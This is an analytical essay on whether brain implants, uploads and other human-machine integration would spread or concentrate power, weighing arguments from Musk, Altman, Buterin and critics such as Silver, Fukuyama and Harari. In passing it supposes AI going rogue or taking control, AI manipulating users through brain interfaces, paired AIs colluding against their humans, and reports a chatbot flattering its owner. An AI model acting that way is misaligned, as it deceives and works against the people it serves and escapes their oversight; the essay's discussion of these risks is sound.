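# Human-machine integration and the distribution of power over time

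## What human-machine integration is and what it means to spread power

Human-machine integration means joining a person's cognition or body to machines so closely that the two act as one unit. Some technologists believe that people will have to do this to keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular with superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. People disagree about whether integration would keep power spread widely or concentrate it in a few hands. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of integration and on whose power is being compared.

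### Degrees of integration

From the loosest to the closest, with an example of each:

1. A phone or AI assistant, such as a chatbot that drafts a letter. The person types or talks, reads the answer, and can put the machine away.
2. A worn sensor, such as a watch that tracks its wearer's pulse all day without waiting for instructions.
3. A prosthesis or exoskeleton, such as an artificial hand that closes when its wearer tenses a muscle in the forearm.
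4. A brain implant, such as NEO, a device from the Shanghai company Neuracle that picks up brain signals inside the skull and uses them to move a robotic glove.
5. An upload, also called a whole brain emulation: a working copy of a particular person's mind that runs on a computer. A startup called Nectome has proposed a service of this kind. According to Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has signed up to have it done when he dies.

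The first four exist in 2026. Nobody has yet made an upload of a human being.

Brain-computer interfaces are devices that link the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain, writing signals to it, or both. Some are implanted, but very few people have an implant. China's regulator approved one called NEO in March 2026, and China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) reported that no invasive device of this type had reached the market anywhere before. Its electrodes rest on the brain's outer covering, and a computer decodes the signals they pick up. BrainFacts' *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* (2026) explains that NEO is for people aged 18 to 60 who are partially paralyzed from a neck injury but can still move their upper arms somewhat. By mid-November, doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it. The Chinese trade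 report *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), from 科技区角, counted about 120 people in China who had by then lived with some brain implant for more than a month. That count combines several research teams, so it is not directly comparable to the 21 trial participants that the American company Neuralink disclosed in January. NEO is approved to restore a lost grasp, and healthy people cannot buy an implant to think faster.

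Some designs fall between the steps. Subsense, a Californian startup, wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a cap, so the user would not need surgery. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up.

People disagree about where integration begins on this scale. A person and a chatbot form at least a human-AI team, meaning a person and an AI system working together on one task through any interface, but many would say the two do not yet act as one unit. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil sees a less sharp divide. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he treated the phone as an early stage of integration, held back because "phones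 are a little slow" and people have to type.

His complaint is about bandwidth, the amount of information, in bits, that passes between a person and a machine each second. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) thought that even 100 bits per second straight from the brain would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. He also warned that putting a grid of fast receivers into a brain would not by itself enable the brain to use them.

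### Whose power, compared with whose

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes against opposition. Someone who becomes able to calculate faster gains a capability, but she gains power only if it helps her get her way when somebody resists. A device that makes everybody equally more capable may therefore leave each person's power over the others unchanged. Some of the promised benefits of integration are positional goods, meaning that their value to the holder depends on others having less of them. Quicker reactions at an auction, for example, help a bidder only while the other bidders are slower, whereas a better memory makes a long novel more enjoyable whoever else has one.

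Power is distributed when many independent people or groups can affect outcomes and block one another, and concentrated when one person or a small group can get its way against everyone else. Most real arrangements lie between the two. People who disagree about whether integration would spread power are often considering the balance of power between different pairs of parties.

One comparison is among humans, either between the integrated and the rest or between the rich and the poor. Vinge had this in mind when he wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Another is between humans and AI systems, which he also touched on when he described humankind passing from "center stage". The third is between the people who use the technology and those who make or run it. Torres raises it by asking who will own the computers on which digital minds exist, and in the same passage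 asks who will get the chance to merge at all. These are separate questions, since everyone might get access while a single firm owned all the machines, but Torres treats both as having one obvious answer, that tech billionaires will keep the merge for themselves.

Giving more people a technology can equalize power among them while increasing its maker's power over them. Suppose two of a town's ten traders have implants that let them win nine out of ten disputes with the other eight. The company that makes the implants then gives one to everybody else, so each trader has an even chance against any other. But the company can switch off any implant remotely. Before, it could do this to only two traders, and the other eight had no implant to lose by opposing it. Now it can do it to all ten, and a trader whose implant is switched off for opposing the company goes back to losing nine out of ten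 disputes with neighbours whose implants still work.

An AI system might also trade in the same town. If the implants raise a trader's chance of beating it from one in ten to three in ten, the gap between humans and AI narrows. But if the AI system then improves faster than the implants do, the traders may be back at one in ten within a few years, equal to one another but usually losing to the AI. So "integration spreads power" can be true of one comparison and false of the other two. The word "independent" in the definition of distributed power also matters a lot, because ten people who all depend on one supplier are not ten independent centres of power in any dispute where the supplier takes an interest.

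The comparison between humans and AI systems also assumes that an integrated person still counts as human, and even that she is still the same person. In a passage that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprints, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Torres doubts that uploads, at least, would count as human, because they would differ from us so much that we would class them as a new species. If either is right, a person could not keep her power by merging, because somebody or something else would end up holding it. This worry hardly applies to a watch or an artificial hand, but it grows with the degree of integration, so it is strongest for the forms that advocates think would be needed to match a superintelligence.

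### How the idea developed

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) gave an early and careful account of human-machine integration. He hoped that brains and computers would soon "be coupled together very tightly", like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other. Each partner would do what the other does badly. He distinguished this from two existing arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", a term he took from an earlier writer, the person supplies all the direction and the machine extends the person's reach or sight. In the "humanly extended machine", automation does most of the work and the remaining people handle what engineers failed to automate.

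Part of Licklider's case was a record he kept of his working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. A machine could take over most of that work. He acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate, but few researchers will find the figure implausible.

More important for the question of power, Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". People would set the goals, "of course, at least in the early years".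 Many later advocates of merging want it to keep people beside the machines indefinitely, which Licklider did not expect.

He also assumed that one person could not afford a computer, so he pictured "thinking centers" that many users would share over leased lines. From the start, cost separated the people who used the technology from those who ran it.

In 1993, Vinge listed close human-computer interfaces as one of several routes to greater-than-human intelligence. He guessed that amplifying people would be easier than building an AI from scratch, because nature has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but concluded that he could not say so. Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, he reasoned, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human one.

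In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts that our biological thinking will merge with our technology. He calls the culmination of this merger the Singularity, after which there will be no distinction between human and machine. He expects it in 2045, and told Science Friday in 2024 that he was "sticking with that prediction". By then, he expects, people will connect their brains wirelessly to the cloud, and information they now have to look up will appear as thoughts. According to the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), intelligence will increase a millionfold.

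Kurzweil gets the date by extending a plot of how many calculations per second a constant dollar buys. The number rises from 0.000007 in 1939 to 135 billion in recent years, which forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, if the line continues to the mid-2040s, the computing capacity produced each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. This argument is about how much computing there will be, and does not bear directly on how well anyone will be able to connect a brain to it. That depends on surgery, materials and neuroscience, which need not follow the same curve.

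The timing in Kurzweil's forecast also matters for power. He expects human-level AI around 2029 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*) and the merger about sixteen years later. According to his publisher's summary, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s. On these dates, people would live for years alongside machines far more capable than themselves before they could merge with them. After the merger, the added part of their minds would sit in the cloud, on computers that currently belong mostly to a handful of companies.

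Companies that said they aimed to merge humans with machines appeared in the 2010s. Kernel's *Our story* (2016) described a future in which "we humans maintain and expand our authorial power" and advanced intelligence is a collaboration of the natural and the artificial. IOL's *Putting computer in brain no longer science fiction* reported that Kernel's founder, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, wanted to boost the brain so that people could keep up with machines, but the chip Kernel was building was for people with neurological damage. Elon Musk's Neuralink likewise began its trials with paralysed patients. So far, people have founded companies to help humans keep up with AI, but the first users have been medical patients.

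The newest large entrant is Merge Labs, whose mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". It raised about $250 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI is an investor, and Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity. OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it will work with Merge on AI models, and that brain-computer interfaces will benefit from AI operating systems that "interpret intent" from noisy signals. This is an early sign of how the comparisons might interact, because a device meant to help people keep up with AI may depend on an AI developer to work out what its wearer wants.

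### Why the long run is a separate question

The effect of human-machine integration on power over decades is harder to judge than the value of next year's implant, because early arrangements may become hard to reverse. With a single implant, trials can show whether it works, buyers can wait for a better one, and a poor design can drop out of the market.

One reason is compounding advantage, a lead that grows because having more capability makes it easier to gain more. Suppose two people start level, and one improves by 20 per cent a year and the other by 10. The first is 9 per cent ahead after one year and about 2.4 times as capable after ten. Diffusion, the spread of a technology or of control over it from its first holders to others, works against this. Kurzweil appeals to diffusion when he points out that few people expected to carry phones everywhere and now everybody does. Vinge feared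 an elite, but he noted that in the modern world losers tend to copy the winners' tricks. Whether an early lead lasts depends on whether it compounds faster than others can copy it.

The other reason is dependence, which can be harder to escape with an implant than with a phone. A person can change phones in an afternoon, but replacing an implant may take an operation, and by then she may rely on it to move or communicate. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) includes the loss of functions on which participants may depend among the outcomes in published studies. Someone who relies on an implant in this way has little leverage over whoever maintains it, and a society in which most people did so would find the terms hard to renegotiate.

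This doesn't prove that early choices will settle the matter. Vinge thought nobody could stop the technology, because each advance gives such a competitive edge that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. But he thought people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push can start an avalanche in one direction rather than another. He admitted that it may not be clear beforehand which push is right.

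## The case that integration open to all would keep power spread

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have each argued that people should merge with AI. All three want to avoid a future in which something else runs the world and humans live as dependants. But their arguments start from different worries, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

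### Musk: an AI that is part of the person

In interviews for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Tim Urban's 2017 essay on his blog Wait But Why, Musk explained why he founded Neuralink. He thought it obvious that AI would far surpass human intelligence, and his two main fears were that a small group might monopolise it or that it might go rogue. Two years earlier he had told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI at all. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect, and he was looking for the least dangerous way to live with such AI.

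Musk's answer to monopoly was to put AI in many hands. If everyone comes from Krypton, he argued, nobody's strength is a problem, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a serious one. On this view, the danger depends much more on the gap between one actor and the rest than on how strong any actor is. Musk reasoned the same way about democracy. He thought a wise philosopher king would be fine, but most dictators turn out to be horrible, so people sensibly settle for a mediocre system that avoids the worst. The Superman comparison was about OpenAI, which he and Altman had set up to publish its discoveries so that many developers would reach powerful AI at about the same time. Urban then applied the comparison to people with brain interfaces.

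Distributing AI widely doesn't prevent it from going rogue, since a million separate systems could all be uncontrollable. Musk proposed addressing this risk with a faster connection between people and AI. He argued that someone typing on a phone with two thumbs sends information too slowly to keep up with a fast AI, which would "go by itself". He thought an AI was more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them. With a fast enough connection, it would instead become a third layer of the mind, alongside the limbic system (older brain structures involved in hunger and fear) and the cortex (which reasons and plans). A hungry person says "I'm hungry" without crediting her limbic system, and Musk expects that she would likewise regard an answer worked out by her AI as her own.

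This analogy has some merit, because every human brain already contains a simpler system that sets goals for a more capable one. The cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, yet much of what it does serves the limbic system's drives. But the two developed together in one body, and neither survives without the other. The AI layer that Musk has in mind would run in the cloud, where it could outlive its user and serve other people. A faster connection would help a person steer an AI, but it would also give the AI more influence over her. Wait But Why warns that a hacker with access to a brain interface might change someone's vote without her noticing, and an AI with goals of its own would have the same access.

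If integration worked for everyone who wanted it, there would be, in Musk's words, "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who decide about the future together. Each would hold a small share of the world's AI and could use it for self-defense, so no single individual with superhuman power could do much harm. Musk saw the alternative as people becoming something like house cats, and he added that this would be one of the good outcomes.

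Urban asked whether a brain interface would be enough, given that computers would still think much faster than people. Musk conceded that extra bandwidth would not solve all problems, but said it was "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction. That is a fair defence of doing the research, but his argument needs more, because people who remain far behind might still be too slow for an AI to bother with.

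He also worried that superintelligence would arrive long before the interface. He guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use one in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. That period is almost over, and implants are still for patients. Ramez Naam, a technologist whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take 50 years before people began getting them for non-medical reasons.

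### Altman: one team instead of two species

Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* is more concerned with rivalry than with bandwidth. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, even if neither bears the other any malice. He therefore thinks it safer for humans and AI to form one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, he suspects, humans will be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role.

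Altman asks less of the technology than Musk does. For him, merging could mean electrodes in the brain, but it could also mean everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". People would not have to think as fast as an AI so long as both wanted compatible things. His argument therefore depends less on advances in hardware, but he has to explain why people and AIs would want compatible things. Humans are already one species, yet they have fought each other over dominance throughout recorded history. A team needs members who care about one another, and neither electrodes nor chatbots would obviously make them do so.

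The argument also barely addresses equality among humans. People and AI could be at peace in a world where a few thousand merged people governed everybody else. One could extend Altman's reasoning to rule this out. If only some people merge, the merged and the unmerged become two groups that both want to be on top, and conflict follows, so avoiding conflict requires that merging be open to all. But Altman doesn't draw this conclusion, and his own account of how far merging has gone suggests that it concentrates power. He believed the merge had already begun, because phones control what people do, social media feeds control how they feel and search engines control what they think. The algorithms behind these products optimize for whatever goals their creators set, and Altman admitted that he had a very hard time resisting them. If this was the start of the merge, it gave a few companies influence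 over billions of people.

Altman's more recent involvement has been through a company, Merge Labs, and the public statements about it have focused less on which species ends up dominant than on the kind of interface and its usefulness. Altman has said that he is uncomfortable with the surgery Neuralink's implants require, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. By the time Merge Labs announced itself, he had been talking about an external device for at least three years, as Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports. OpenAI justified its investment by arguing that technology gets more powerful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain-computer interfaces would let anyone interact with AI seamlessly.

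Merge Labs says on its hiring page that its purpose is "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It plans to do this with devices that connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. The founders plan to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, while implanted electrodes reach a few millimetres. Co-founder Alex Blania told Core Memory that such a device matters as much as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) because it would make that intelligence "meaningful to us". Another co-founder, Mikhail Shapiro, wants as many people as possible to be able to use the device.

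So the company aims for wide access, and "agency" is at least related to power, but nobody quoted here describes the device as a check on AI or on other people. Wide access is also a long way off. According to Core Memory, making enough of the gene therapy for one adult costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At $200,000 each, treating a billion people would cost more than the world produces in a year. The price would presumably fall a lot, but Blania expects the work to take many years.

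### Buterin: humans as the superintelligence

Buterin came to support merging humans with machines partly because he feared what people might do to stop dangerous AI. He was replying to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Fortune (2023) noted that he shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but asked for more caution about AI. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that small groups can work on AI with ordinary hardware, so somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government is powerful enough to find and stop them all. He adds that a superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than people, who could not compete with it using hand-operated tools. He concludes that if a superintelligence is going to run the world anyway, humans will keep real control over their future only if they become superintelligent themselves.

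The argument depends heavily on the "if". Someone who expects governments to hold AI below that level, or expects a separate superintelligence to defer reliably to people, doesn't need the rest of it. But Buterin has a good reply to anyone who would hand the problem to a central authority. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in 2024 that many people might accept their own government ruling the world, and asked them to imagine instead that a dice roll chose which major government would rule. He comes from Russia, and described how the state there lets a protest happen, identifies the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knocks on their doors days or months later.

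Buterin also proposed to Wiblin that people integrate with AI gradually. They would start with AI tools controlled by keyboard and mouse, then add eye tracking and a little brain scanning, then move to brain-computer interfaces, and finally upload themselves. The interfaces would cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. With keyboard-and-mouse tools, the person already does much of the steering. Buterin found that getting a specific picture from an image generator often took twenty rounds of corrections, and that AI helped him most in fields where he was a beginner. If this is true of most people, the looser forms of integration narrow the gaps in ability between them, though one programmer's experience is weak evidence and implants may behave differently.

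Buterin's argument puts more weight on who builds the interfaces than Musk's or Altman's does. In the same interview he called closed source especially dangerous when the hardware reads minds, and asked whether people really want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload them. CryptoSlate's *Buterin sees benefit of ‘uploading’ minds and need for open-source innovation* reports his worries that the changes may be irreversible and may give more power to people who already have it. He would therefore like the field to be led by a security-focused open-source movement, whose designs anybody could inspect and copy, instead of closed corporations and venture capital funds. Merge Labs, a private, venture-backed company, looks much more like what he hoped to avoid. Open designs would let outsiders look for hidden channels and let rival firms build compatible devices, but they would not by themselves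 give an individual wearer control of her own device.

In his later essays, Buterin writes less about merging and more about defence and the spread of control. Bitcoinist quotes him in January 2025 as saying that it's "not clear that the default outcome is automatically positive". He was still interested in interfaces, and in the same essay, translated into Chinese as *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), he counts open-source imaging tools for them among the year's progress. In a December 2025 essay translated by ChainCatcher, he argues that distance and the difficulty of coordinating many people once limited how large any power could grow, but no longer do. ForkLog describes his remedy as "forced diffusion", the deliberate spreading of control over technologies.

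Buterin continued to discuss these themes in 2026. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. A month later, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

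Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a balance among many superintelligent AIs could easily be unstable, because a small lead might widen. It isn't clear why attaching a person to each AI, as he proposes, would make the balance steadier.

### The argument they share

Leaving the differences aside, the common argument needs something like these premises:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided humans, and nobody will prevent this. (Empirical.)
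2. People closely joined to AI will be able to keep up with AI systems that are not joined to anyone, and will get that far before such systems take control. (Empirical: pace.)
3. Nearly everyone who wants to join will be able to, on similar terms, before the first to do so build a lasting lead. (Empirical: access.)
4. Each person will direct what she and her AI do together, rather than the device's maker, her government or the AI itself. (Empirical: control.)
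5. Many actors with great and roughly equal power will hold one another in check, and will neither fight ruinously nor combine into a bloc that rules the rest. (Political.)

If all of these premises are true, power stays distributed among humans. Musk's version of the argument depends on all of them. Altman's depends less on the premise about pace, because the team he describes could include people slower than the AI. He says little about access or how humans would balance one another. Buterin gives the most thought to control.

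The case needs all five premises to be true, and none of them is absurd. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, all five would have about a 33 per cent chance of being true together. They aren't independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the combined chance shrinks. Who would end up with the power depends on which premise fails. It would be AI systems if people can't keep pace with them, an integrated elite if not everyone gets access, and whoever runs the devices if users don't control them.

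Another question is what close integration adds to giving everybody a good AI assistant. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI might kill everyone by 2030. He recommends something close to an assistant for everybody. He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them, which doesn't require an implant.

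Musk would object that a separate AI will drift away from its user, and Buterin, based on his 2023 views, would object that working by hand is too slow. The speed objection seems stronger. If developers can make an AI loyal, it can be loyal without a connection to the user's brain, and people could get much of the balance they want while keeping the two separate. If developers can't, it is hard to see how a faster connection would make the AI loyal. Musk's best answer is probably that a layer that developed alongside one person, and learned everything through her, would come to have her goals. Nobody has yet built anything close enough to this to find out.

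### Whether many powerful actors balance one another

Evidence about devices, prices and ownership bears on the empirical premises. The political premise can be false even if everyone has an equal, working connection, so we can assume that here and ask whether a balance of power would follow.

If one of a thousand equals wants to rule, he has only a thousandth of the total strength. He also needs the others to keep complying for years, so they have a reason to unite against him and the time to do it. Each would rather someone else took the risk of resisting, but people have often overcome this problem. This is the sound part of the Krypton comparison. Buterin accepts it, at least for the past. He told 80,000 Hours that any political theory based on experience before superintelligence would favor many AIs over one.

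The risk that some people would combine against the others is harder to dismiss. A group of 501 of the thousand could overpower the rest, and a much smaller bloc could do it if the rest were disorganised. Buterin's point about distance and coordination applies here, because people whose minds exchanged information quickly could organise more easily than any army or ministry does today. Close integration might therefore remove one of the remaining obstacles to very large powers. It would also help resisters organise, but they would have to bring in a great many people, while a bloc that moved early would need only enough to beat opponents who hadn't yet organised. The AI halves of the pairs might also cooperate with each other against their humans' interests, and equality among the humans would not protect against that.

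The Superman comparison leaves out the difference between ruling and destroying. A ruler has to hold on to power day after day, and other people can take it back. A Superman might destroy a city in an afternoon, and the survivors' equal strength would not help the people he had killed. If everyone in a population of eight billion had the means to kill millions, and only one person in a hundred million wanted to, there would still be 80 people with both the means and the desire.

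The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this worry. It holds that some technologies would make devastation so easy that civilisation would probably not survive them without much stronger policing than it has now. Buterin complains that people who discuss the hypothesis often assume that the only solution is a single dominant power that watches everyone. If those people are right, giving great power to everybody would require the concentration of power that its advocates wanted to avoid.

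He replies that defence should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. If people and buildings are hard enough to harm, nobody has to watch everyone. His example is an engineered epidemic. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate notice to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immune defences in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the measures would bring that down to one or fewer, and the outbreak would stop growing.

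He makes similar arguments about software and persuasion. He expects defenders to have the advantage once developers can use AI to find the bugs in their code before releasing it. And a person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could use a slightly weaker AI to analyse its claims.

The epidemic arithmetic is sound, but it depends heavily on adoption. If the better air reached only half of the places where people infect each other, it would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the three measures together would cut it by a factor of about 7. Each person with measles would then infect roughly two others, and the outbreak would spread. Buterin expects that a world with very advanced AI could install lamps, filters and sensors quickly, which seems right about manufacturing. But somebody has to decide to install them before the first attack. People dealt with smog and the thinning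 ozone layer only after years of visible damage, and an engineered pandemic may not leave that much time.

Buterin names other conditions. Local authorities would have to run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI, and that AI would have to be unable to hack everyone's defences at once or persuade people that defending themselves is pointless. He grants that the biological measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise), but he thinks people could find defences against these too. He calls the whole argument speculative.

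Buterin holds that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so the political premise depends on the premises about pace and access. Rough equality lets people build working defences, and those defences keep equally powerful people from being deadly to one another. A world that already had both might keep them for a long time, but without one it would be hard to get the other.

He doesn't think defences have to be perfect. A high probability that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose. The same goes for a human who hopes to rule. But the 80 people who only want to destroy have no position to protect, so the filters have to work against them.

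## The case that integration would concentrate power

The balance that Musk and Buterin hope for requires people to be roughly equal and to control their own devices. Critics expect integration to undermine one or both of these conditions. Some think an enhanced class would gain a growing advantage over everyone else. Others think the owners of the technology would rule its users, or that governments would use it to make dictatorship permanent. Any of these could happen without the others.

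### A divided humanity

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, gave the best-known picture of a divided humanity in his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*. Campaigners against genetic modification were still criticising him for it in 2006, in GM Watch's *The biotechnology culture clash*. Prospect's *Two tiers for the future* describes his scenario, set in the United States 300 years from now. A tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes that geneticists added to them as embryos or to their ancestors. They control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. The other nine tenths, the "Naturals", work as labourers and low-paid servants, and their schools teach them only what those jobs require. For the first two centuries, some Natural families could afford to buy their children into the upper class. But each GenRich generation adds new genes to the ones it inherited,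 so the gap widens and hardly anyone now crosses it. By the end, 90 per cent of the few mixed couples are infertile, and the classes are becoming separate species.

This advantage compounds through genes. Children inherit their parents' enhancements, and in Silver's story geneticists add new ones only to embryos, never to adults. Implants aren't inherited, and adults can get them. A forty-year-old cleaner could in principle buy the same device as a banker's daughter, or a newer and better one. Implants also wouldn't make mixed couples infertile. But a gap in devices might open within a couple of decades, because electronics companies bring out new models every year or two and rich parents can leave their children the money for upgrades. Silver's gap takes centuries to open because it grows by one step per generation. The device gap would also be easier to close, depending on prices and on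 how fast rivals copied the best models.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama grounds human dignity in what he calls Factor X, a complex bundle of traits that only humans have. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he argues that people accept equal rights because they believe everyone has a human essence that matters far more than differences in looks or intelligence. If some people modify that essence, he writes, they may claim superior rights, and "the first victim of transhumanism might be equality". *All Too Human*, an In These Times review of *Our Posthuman Future*, describes a society in which the enhanced come to see themselves as natural aristocrats and the poor, calmed by drugs, accept their place.

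Fukuyama told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that bad nutrition in the Middle Ages left poor people shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats. He thinks these differences strengthened the belief that the classes should have different political standing, and he expects a similar call for "different classes of rights" if elites separate themselves genetically. He considers heritable changes much more consequential than changes that are not passed on. But his medieval example depends on food at least as much as on genes, so a better implant could presumably also help make a ruling class look natural. He also told Walker that he expects computers and human brains to merge gradually.

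In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, which means raising important human abilities to levels far beyond what is now possible. One of his main targets is Kurzweil's proposal to merge with computers. Agar thinks that the value of many experiences is relative to the species having them, so a radically enhanced person might lose interest in the things that made her life worth improving. If he is right, enhanced and unenhanced people would have less and less in common and would find it harder to regard each other as members of one community. His argument applies to any sufficiently large change, whatever causes it.

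In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari is more concerned with whether the enhanced would need anyone else. He argues that twentieth-century states looked after the health and education of the masses partly because armies and factories needed them. Once machines can fight and work, elites may lose interest in people who are no longer useful and spend the money on upgrading themselves, by genetic engineering or by connecting their bodies to computers. Unlike Silver's Naturals, who still do the work and could go on strike, Harari's "useless class" would have no work to withhold.

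Harari's argument also applies to devices because it doesn't depend on genes. But the main threat in it is AI, which would take away ordinary people's leverage by replacing them, even if no rich person ever got an implant. Enhancement would then make the elite harder to remove. If implants kept ordinary workers useful, however, wide access to implants would be a remedy for the problem Harari describes. Whether being useful has protected people since the days of mounted knights is a historical question.

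Other writers have raised the same worry about brain devices in particular. Futurism reports that the Morningside Group, made up of 27 neuroscientists, ethicists and other experts, warned in *Nature* that the technology could worsen social inequality. A Quartz article raises the concern that high prices will create a "super-class", and calls for industry leaders to make their products affordable. That seems a weak safeguard, since those leaders would be among the first members of that class.

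Integration would concentrate power only if the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people lasted long enough for the enhanced to stop needing others or stop recognising them as equals. The philosopher Allen Buchanan answers the concern about recognition well in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), arguing that unequal ability need not mean unequal moral status or rights. He treats moral status as a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons and answer to others for their actions has the full moral status of a person, and reasoning better doesn't increase it. Similarly, a lawyer who understands a contract in half the time has no more right to sign it than any other adult who understands it.

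Fukuyama accepts that equality already survives large differences in intelligence. This supports Buchanan, because it isn't obvious why somewhat larger differences would destroy that equality. Fukuyama would say that enhancement changes the human essence, but many enhancements don't seem to. A critic in Reason points out that antidepressants alter people's moods without making them any less human, and a memory implant seems similar.

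Buchanan's argument is about how the enhanced ought to treat everyone else, and they might ignore it. Medieval aristocrats had no good argument for their superiority, yet they believed in it for centuries. Equal moral status also allows some inequality in law. Fukuyama mentioned to Walker that children can't vote and people with severe Alzheimer's can't drive, because societies require a certain level of competence for both. If ballots, contracts and traffic came to be designed for people with implants, a legislature could raise the required level without calling the unenhanced inferior. And because people can have full moral status but no leverage, Buchanan's argument doesn't answer Harari's worry.

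### Rule by makers and owners

*Tech oligarchs on the brain*, a 2026 editorial in Norway's main medical journal, is about the owners of implant companies, including Musk (Neuralink), Altman (Merge Labs) and Jeff Bezos (a co-owner of Synchron). It argues that the owners of social media platforms turned data about people's behaviour into profit and political influence, and that society failed to regulate them. It calls on governments to settle who owns data from the brain before the same thing happens again.

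While the editorial warns about what owners could do to their users, Torres expects the owners to keep most people from becoming users at all. As evidence, Torres points to billionaires' gated communities and apocalypse bunkers, and cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thinks billionaires see uploading as an escape from a world they are destroying. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* likewise raises the question of why billionaires who control superintelligence would let the world's poor join them.

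These two fears assume different motives. A company that depends on sales earns far more from a billion customers than from a thousand, so it has good reason to give most people access and then keep them dependent. The bunkers are weak evidence against this, because men who build bunkers also run companies that sell to everyone. Exclusion makes more sense for an owner whose AI already produces everything he wants, since he no longer needs customers. So Torres's prediction seems to require that most people have already become economically unnecessary, much as Harari expects. The editorial's fear could come true earlier, because it requires only ordinary commercial motives.

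It matters whether the same person owns both the implant and the AI it connects to. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* argues that nobody should trust Musk with both. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, envisions an otherwise healthy person getting one of its implants within three or four years. He thinks users could then speak to the latest AI models "at the speed of thought" and hear the replies through earphones. The article assumes the model would be Musk's chatbot, Grok, which it says began telling users that Musk was among the ten greatest minds in history.

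Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen can laugh it off and open a different chatbot. With an implant, she might not be able to switch, because a company that owns both the implant and the AI can refuse to let rival AIs connect. If separate companies own them, the AI developer decides what the AI tells her but depends on the implant maker for access to her brain. Either company would need the other's help to steer her, while a single owner could do it alone. Altman's ties to both OpenAI and Merge Labs raise a similar concern.

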